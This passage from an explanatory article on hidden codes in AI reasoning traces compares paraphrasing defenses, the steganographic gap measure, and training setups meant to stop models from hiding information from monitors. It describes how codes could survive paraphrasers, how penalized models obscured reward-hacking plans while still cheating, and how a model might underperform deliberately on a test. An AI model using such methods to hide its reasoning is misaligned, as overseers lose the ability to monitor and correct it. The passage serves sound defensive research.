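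Anwar and colleagues tested this step on their six planted codes in loan summaries, with light-rewrite instructions adapted from Roger's. Using a code raised a reader's accuracy on the loan applications from about 70 percent to 100 percent, a benefit of about 30 percentage points. The light rewrite removed none of this benefit for the two codes based on meaning, which Roger's estimate of $r$ doesn't cover. It also removed none for one code based on format and only about 13 percent for the other. Both figures are below the 20 percent that Roger assumed for format-based codes.

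This seriously challenges the limit of 7 points but doesn't directly refute it. The paraphraser was a different model working on a different kind of text, and Anthropic's later instructions for Sonnet 4 called for less copying. Anwar and colleagues also didn't train fresh models on the rewrites, so they tested only the paraphrasing part of the method.

The base model may also fail to learn the code from either set of traces. Both copies would then perform equally well without it, even if the original model depended on it. In Roger and Greenblatt's election example, some training runs meant to teach the model a code failed to teach it accurately, even though the code was very small. However, the subliminal learning experiments suggest that models with the same starting weights as the original are the most likely to pick up a hidden pattern.

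Roger also raises the possibility that a code helped the original model find good solutions during reinforcement learning. The paraphrases would contain those solutions in plain words, and a fresh model could learn them without the code. The test would then correctly show that the finished reasoning works without the code, but it would not detect the code's role in producing that reasoning.

If performance falls, the paraphraser may have removed legitimate reasoning or written in a style that the base model has trouble imitating. Roger tried to limit the style problem by asking for common formatting, but the published samples show some damage to content. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then decided to double-check. The paraphraser changed the decision to double-check into "This is wrong." A model trained on many such passages might learn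 to reject correct results. In the same samples, the paraphraser kept nearly all the equations and the order of the steps, so a code based on which approach to try first would have survived.

The task also affects what an unchanged score means. A compact code is more useful to a model when its reasoning must be short, and Roger's traces came from a model with a generous length limit. Roger thinks the results mostly rule out extensive hidden reasoning under mild pressure to be brief, and would like the experiment repeated with tighter limits.

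Math also gives a model little reason to hide its thinking. Roger chose it because written reasoning helps most there, and because developers do so much reinforcement learning on math and programming that if models develop a code because English is inefficient, it should appear there early. But a model might have more reason to develop a code if its developer penalized certain thoughts. Anthropic tried to avoid rewarding or penalizing the content of Opus 4.6's reasoning, though an error let the reward depend on it in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes. The unchanged score for Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence about a model whose developer does grade its reasoning.

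A developer could check the method by running it on traces with a planted code that is known to raise the score. If the score didn't fall, the method would be too weak to detect that kind of code.

### Comparing two readers

The steganographic gap avoids some of these problems because it measures how much the text helps a second reader that doesn't know the code. In the formula from Anwar and colleagues, $u$ is the best accuracy that a reader can achieve on a task without the text, and $v$ is the best it can achieve with the text. As before, the subscript $R$ stands for the reader that knows the code and $S$ for the outside reader. The gap is

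$$\Delta = (v_R-u_R)-(v_S-u_S).$$

When the text helps the reader that knows the code, dividing $\Delta$ by $v_R-u_R$ gives the normalized gap, the measure used earlier for readers with mismatched codes.

Suppose both readers get 40 percent of questions right without the text. The other accuracies in this invented example depend on which version of the text they receive:

| Text | Reader that knows the code | Outside reader | Gap in points |
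|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Rewrite that removes only the code | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Rewrite that damages only the ordinary content | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Rewrite that states the hidden content openly | 90% | 90% | 0 |

With the original text, the reader that knows the code gains 50 points and the outside reader gains 20, so the normalized gap is 30/50, or 0.6. A developer who tested only the reader that knows the code could not tell whether a drop in its accuracy came from the rewrite removing the code or damaging the ordinary content. Measuring the gap distinguishes the two, because the gap falls to zero in the first case and stays at 30 points in the second.

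The last row shows another way to misread an unchanged score. A paraphraser that can decode the text may write out its meaning, as the trained paraphraser did in the coin-tracking experiment. The reader that can decode the text then performs as well as before, even though the original contained hidden content. The outside reader performs better than before, which reveals that the paraphraser wrote out the hidden content.

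Anwar and colleagues measured the gap for their six loan codes. They trained an outside reader on 1,500 summaries with no code in them, and it reached 68 percent accuracy on new summaries of the same kind. Both readers had to decide from the summary alone, so the researchers took the difference between their accuracies as the gap. They measured it for the original summaries and for the light and heavy rewrites:

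| Where the fact was hidden | Gap with the original text | After the light rewrite | After the heavy rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 34 to 52 points | 29 to 51 | 8 to 13 |
| Wording | 27 to 28 points | −23 to 12 | −32 to −21 |
| Meaning | 28 to 48 points | 29 to 47 | 30 to 42 |

The original summaries had a clear gap for every code, including the two meaning-based codes that paraphrasing could not expose. The gaps below zero come from rewrites that scrambled the code, which left the reader that had learned to rely on it less accurate than the reader that had never known it. The outside reader's accuracy changed by at most 2.7 points between versions, so nearly all of the change in the gap came from the reader that knew the code.

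Each code was worth about 30 points, so the researchers expected gaps of about that size, but two codes gave much larger ones. One code's summaries were longer and more hedged than those the outside reader had trained on, and that reader mostly approved the loan. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 percent, and most of the excess gap disappeared. Rewriting didn't help with the other code, where the larger gap was genuine because the code added misleading claims to some summaries and only the trained reader knew to ignore them.

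### What the comparison assumes

The outside reader has to be about as capable as the model that knows the code, because otherwise the gap also reflects ordinary differences in ability. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues gave one model its own plain reasoning and an outside reader the same reasoning with some of the words in a simple cipher. When the outside reader was another copy of the same model, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. When it was a smaller model, the gap was negative at low levels of encoding, because the smaller model did worse on its own and so gained more from the text. With a weak outside reader, the test could therefore miss a real code.

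An outside reader can also be too weak to follow difficult reasoning, which makes ordinary text look steganographic. Anwar and colleagues suggest testing several outside readers of increasing ability, since a gap that remains with the strongest reader is better evidence of a code. Finding a strong enough reader is hardest for a developer's most capable model, because there may be no equally capable model with different training. The base model is one candidate, but it lacks the training that makes the finished model good at using long reasoning.

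The definition uses the best accuracy each reader can achieve, but the experiments measure what a reader achieves with a particular prompt or amount of training. The measured gap is too large if the outside reader underperforms, and too small if the model that knows the code does. A model that recognizes the test could underperform deliberately. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because ignoring the reasoning entirely would look suspicious, so the model would have to lower its score to match that of an outside reader whose identity the developer can keep secret.

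The developer also has to choose a task with known answers, and the result depends on that choice. Anwar and colleagues encoded the words in some math and exam solutions with a cipher but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the question, because the numbers were enough. The researchers had also inserted a remark about being evaluated into some of the solutions, and when the task was to detect that remark, the gap rose sharply as they encoded more words. They recommend testing a range of tasks based on specific threats.

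Even with a suitable task, the gap can't detect information that the outside reader uses without recognizing it. In the paper's experiment with loan summaries whose tone varied with the applicant's nationality, the gap wasn't positive because the base model decided as well as the trained one. Yet the summaries didn't help either model identify the applicant's nationality. Both could use the tone to make the decision without learning the reason for it. By the paper's definition this isn't steganography, but a monitor looking for discrimination could still miss it.

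The developer must also be able to give the same text to both readers and observe their responses safely, for example in a sandbox. This is usually easy with written reasoning. But the hidden content must affect what the reader does during the test. If the reader stores an instruction and acts on it weeks later, the measured gap will be zero.

The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is for the task, so it can't replace an estimate of capacity. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles a yes-or-no decision, and content irrelevant to the task produces no gap, even if it contains a thousand bits. A developer worried that a model might leak an encryption key, for example, would have to make recovering that key the task.

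## Applying the defenses in training or at run time

A developer can paraphrase a model's reasoning during training or at run time. During reinforcement learning, a paraphraser rewrites the reasoning before the model reads it back, and the reward depends on the answers the model bases on the rewritten text. This is meant to keep the model from learning to hide a code in its reasoning. A paraphraser added at run time, to a finished model that may never have trained with one, has to break any code the model already has.

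### Removing the reward for a code

The argument for intervening in training is that training teaches a model to hide information only if doing so raises the reward, and hidden information can raise the reward only if a later step reads it. If the paraphraser erases the information first, hiding it doesn't raise the reward, so training doesn't reinforce it.

The formula for reinforcement learning makes this more precise. Let $c$ be everything in the writer's context, including any private information, and split the text it writes into a meaning $G$ and a wording $W$. The direction in which training changes the writer's weights $\phi$ then has two parts:

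$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(G\mid c)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(W\mid G,c)\bigr].$$

An ideal paraphraser picks new wording without regard to the old, so the reward $R$ doesn't depend on $W$ once $G$ and $c$ are fixed. The average of $\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(W\mid G,c)$ over the writer's own wordings is always zero, because the probabilities of all wordings add up to 1 for every $\phi$. The wording term is therefore zero. Some wordings will still gain by chance in any one training batch, but none gains systematically. The meaning term is unchanged, so training still reinforces meanings that help the reader.

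*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* adds that a paraphraser in training could stop a model from drifting into a private language. If the reasoning becomes too strange for the paraphraser, the rewrites lose content and the model receives less reward. A weak paraphraser can also lose content from correct reasoning, so training may steer the model away from some of its best ideas.

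All of this assumes that the paraphraser acts before anything reads the hidden code. If it rewrites the trace only once, at the end, training will still reward a code that helps the model reach the right conclusion, as long as the model states that conclusion plainly. The developer therefore has to rewrite each trace piece by piece as the model writes it, throughout training.

The argument also applies only to codes that training rewards. The *Roadmap* considers a model that decides to hide its reasoning from its overseers. A paraphraser used only during training would not disrupt a code the model devised later.

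### What training may select instead

The main objection to training with the defense is that training selects for whatever gets past it. Real paraphrasers copy some wording. Suppose a paraphraser keeps the writer's word 20 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of two synonyms by a coin flip. A reader who infers a hidden bit from one word choice is then right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the writer repeats the bit in five choices and the reader takes the majority, accuracy rises to 68 percent, and with 25 choices to 85 percent. Each added bit of redundancy raises the reward slightly, so training can strengthen the code gradually.

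Information encoded in a choice of meaning doesn't need redundancy to survive paraphrasing, because a faithful paraphraser preserves meaning. Experiments in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* suggest that models may also learn to reason through such choices more easily. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a changing two-valued state while writing an answer to an unrelated question. They told the model how to encode the state and rewarded it for doing so correctly.

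The model never learned to use the code reliably when it was in the formatting of answers to math questions. After 760 training steps, it encoded 69 percent of the values correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers then switched to a packing puzzle, in which the model tries several arbitrary combinations of items and keeps the best. When the model hid the state in its choice of combinations to try, accuracy reached 100 percent within about 20 steps.

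Rewarding only the final answer is closer to how developers train reasoning models. Under that reward, the 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance on the packing puzzle, but a 397-billion-parameter model reached 100 percent accuracy by training step 30. Its encoding became equally accurate, although the encoding was not rewarded directly.

These experiments didn't include a paraphraser, and the models had the code in their instructions. When the 35-billion-parameter model had to design its own code for ordinary answers, its hidden reasoning performed only just above chance. But a paraphraser that kept the packing attempts intact would have preserved the code the models learned quickly and mostly disrupted the one they failed to learn. The paper notes that records of AI agents at work contain many similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names.

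Strong enough training can also teach models to get information past a paraphraser. The *Roadmap* cites a 2024 experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two models trained explicitly to do this succeeded.

### Who adapts last

Roger and Greenblatt assume that the developer trains the paraphraser after freezing the writer, so they left out codes that would stop working once the paraphraser had trained against them. Their limit of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore doesn't apply to a writer that has learned the weaknesses of one fixed paraphraser over a long training run.

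An invented example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a text has 400 kinds of surface choice, a paraphraser erases 95 percent of them, and a code uses 10. A writer that has never trained with the paraphraser picks its 10 without regard to which kinds survive paraphrasing, but one that trains against it can find 10 of the 20 that do.

| Order of events | Choices that survive, out of 10 |
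|---|---|
| The writer learns a code, then the developer adds a paraphraser | 0.5 on average |
| The writer trains against a paraphraser that stays in use | 10 |
| The writer trains against one paraphraser, then the developer switches to another with unrelated gaps | 0.5 on average |
| The same switch, but the new paraphraser shares half of the old one's gaps | About 5 |

Meaning-level choices would survive in every row.

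The *Roadmap* proposes training the model without a paraphraser and adding one only at run time, so that the model can't adapt to it during training. If performance holds up, that is some evidence against a code, subject to the same doubts as the distillation tests. If the model turns out to have learned a code, the developer can train it again with one paraphraser and deploy it with a very different one, hoping that a code fitted to the first won't get past the second. The risk, shown in the last row of the table, is that two paraphrasers from different companies may have many of the same gaps, because language models learn from much of the same text.

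Varying the paraphraser during training reduces the reward for exploiting any one of them. If the developer picks one of four at random each time, a feature of the text that only one of them leaves intact survives a quarter of the time. A redundant code could still combine features that different paraphrasers leave intact, and the model still gets the full reward for using any feature that all four leave intact.

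The developer can also retrain the paraphraser after training the writer. The paraphraser that Anwar and colleagues trained to expose a coin-tracking code had the advantage of learning from traces from a model that already had the code. That advantage lasts only until the developer trains the writer again with the new paraphraser in place, since the writer can then adapt to it.

### Penalizing text and rewriting it

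Roger and Greenblatt's proposal to penalize text that is hard to paraphrase is another way to limit what training selects. A penalty creates different incentives from a rewrite, however. Suppose a monitor flags certain text and the developer subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward whenever it does. For a text $A$, the total is

$$R(A) - \lambda\,m(A),$$

where $m(A)$ is 1 if the monitor flags the text and 0 if it doesn't. If the model replaces a flagged phrase with a substitute that it understands equally well, $R$ stays the same and the total rises by $\lambda$. The penalty thus pays for the substitute. With a paraphraser $P$ and no penalty, the reward is $R(P(A))$. The substitute then gains nothing, because the paraphraser either turns it back into ordinary words, copies it, or loses its meaning.

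Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, found that models do learn such substitutes. When the researchers penalized certain strings in a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, the model replaced them with other text and continued to solve the task in the same way. Further tests confirmed that it relied on the substitutes. It also replaced strings of the same type that had not appeared in that round of training, so it had learned something more general than a list of replacements. It did not hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which *Learning Steganography Is Easy* found to be much harder.

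Even a penalty on the final output can change the reasoning. In *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles it could solve only by cheating, either by altering the program that checked the answer or by reading the answer from it. They penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the model's output but never graded its reasoning. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning too, although the model kept reading the answer and its success rate didn't fall.

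When they instead penalized any mention of reading the checking program, as judged by another model, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower. That loss may have been temporary, because a run four times as long reached 87 percent, compared with an average of 82.6 percent for the shorter runs. Paraphrasing could not have restored these mentions once the model had stopped writing them.

Penalizing text that is hard to paraphrase is less risky than penalizing a topic, because the model can comply by writing plainly and doesn't have to conceal anything. But it still trains the model to satisfy a judge. In the reinforcement learning experiments on formatting codes, the model learned within about 100 steps to pass on a given message almost perfectly, even though the researchers reduced the reward when a monitor flagged the text as suspicious. A meaning-level code in plain prose might incur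 no penalty.

Paraphrasing during training can also act as a penalty. If the paraphraser tends to soften or leave out a certain topic, reasoning that mentions the topic openly loses useful content and gets less reward. Training then favors expressing the same thought in a form that the paraphraser will keep.

Removing all penalties would not fully solve the problem. Anwar and colleagues, in their paper on monitorability and information theory, found that reasoning could become misleading even when training put no pressure on it. They also report that their own training objective prevented this under explicit pressure.

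*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tries to make reasoning easier to monitor without using a monitor's verdicts as feedback, so that training does not give the model a particular monitor to evade. It acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that the model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively.

### Separate models for reasoning and answering

In 2024, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dividing the work between two models with a paraphraser between them. According to the *Roadmap*, one model reads the question and writes the reasoning, and the paraphraser produces several versions of that reasoning. The second model reads the question and one of the versions, then writes the answer. Training updates both models according to the quality of the answer, but not the paraphraser.

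Separating the reasoning model from the answering model addresses one cause of the effect that Marks and colleagues observed. When the same weights write both reasoning and output, training the output to avoid a subject also changes the reasoning. With separate weights, the answering model can learn to be tactful while training puts less pressure on the reasoning model to change its reasoning. The paraphraser then makes it harder for the two models to develop a code based on wording. If the developer collects an answer from each version of the reasoning, the reasoning gets a high average reward only when it works in several wordings.

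The two models still train together, so they could develop a code based on meaning. The paraphraser also does not affect a code that the reasoning model uses before it passes on the trace.

Marks and colleagues tried a simplified version with two models and no paraphraser. In a puzzle about which objects activate a detector, they penalized the word "detector" in the output. When one model wrote both the reasoning and the output, the word could disappear from the reasoning too. When separate models wrote them, the word sometimes remained in the reasoning, but the results varied widely between runs. They consider this some positive evidence for separating the models.

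They also describe a cause of the effect that remains even with separate weights. The answering model responds to what it reads, so when the reasoning avoids a subject, the output is more likely to avoid it too. That output gets a higher reward, and training then reinforces the reasoning that led to it. A paraphraser would not prevent this, since its paraphrase would leave out the same subject.

Two other proposals in the *Roadmap* use frozen models in training. In the first, by Caleb Biddulph, the model being trained writes the reasoning up to a random point, where a frozen model takes over. Training updates the first model only on its last step before the handover. This rewards steps that the frozen model can use, but not earlier steps that might have set up a private code. The method might also slow learning.

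The other, called trusted KV caching, changes the internal vectors that a Transformer stores for earlier text. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning processes the same text, and the model in training has to use the copy's vectors instead of its own. If training has given some phrase a private meaning, the frozen copy's vectors won't reflect it. The two models start out identical, so the substitution doesn't reduce performance at first. However, the frozen copy has to run alongside the model in training throughout. The protection is incomplete because the model might still decode the original words in a single pass.

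Published trials of rewriting inside reinforcement learning have had aims other than defending against hidden content. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (2025) has a model rewrite its own thinking to make it better organized and more accurate. The model is told to use simple, everyday language and may cut wordy sentences that add nothing. Such rewriting might disrupt some codes by accident, but a model that rewrites its own text can recognize a code and preserve it.

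The *Roadmap* outlines an experiment that would test paraphrasing and similar methods directly. A model learns to write programs and is rewarded for passing visible tests, while other tests stay hidden from it. If its scores rise on the visible tests but fall on the hidden ones, it is exploiting the visible tests instead of solving the problems. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and penalizes any plan to exploit the tests, a penalty known to make models hide such plans. The researchers would then add a defense and measure how quickly the model improves and how long it can train before it starts cheating without the monitor noticing. A good defense would delay undetected cheating without slowing improvement much.

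### Time, tokens and unfamiliar text

Running a paraphraser during training takes compute for every practice trace. The added delay matters less than at run time, because developers generate many traces at once and can work on some while others wait to be paraphrased. At run time, paraphrasing takes compute for every request, and the user has to wait for it to finish.

If a paraphraser writes about as much text as the reasoning model, the delay depends on their relative speeds. A paraphraser twice as fast as the model, as in Roger and Greenblatt's test, adds 50 percent to the time the model takes to write its reasoning, and one ten times as fast adds 10 percent. A trace of 20,000 tokens written at 100 tokens per second takes 200 seconds, so paraphrasing would add 100 seconds in the first case and 20 in the second.

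Paraphrasing adds more tokens than the delay suggests. The paraphraser reads the 20,000 tokens and writes about 20,000 more, which the model then reads. Reading is much faster than writing, and a small paraphraser is cheap, so the price in that test rose by only about 5 percent. It would rise far more if following the text required a paraphraser almost as large as the reasoning model.

The delay also depends on when the rewriting happens. In Kokotajlo's design, the trace is complete before the paraphraser starts, so 20 copies could each rewrite a twentieth of it in parallel. At 200 tokens per second per copy, a 20,000-token trace would take about 5 seconds instead of 100. A defense against codes within the trace can't save time this way, because the model has to wait for each rewritten piece before it writes the next.

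Run-time rewriting can also lower accuracy by making the text unfamiliar to the model. In Roger's exploratory runs, using marked blocks without paraphrasing lowered accuracy on the MATH problems by 7 percent. If adding a paraphraser brought the total loss to 9 percent, most of that loss would come from the blocks. A fair test would therefore compare rewritten blocks with blocks passed back unchanged.

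A developer could probably avoid much of this loss by training the model to work in blocks from the start, without paraphrasing them. The model would get used to the format without adapting to a paraphraser, which the developer could then add at run time. However, the model would not be used to text in another model's style, and training would still reward any hidden code that helped it do the task.
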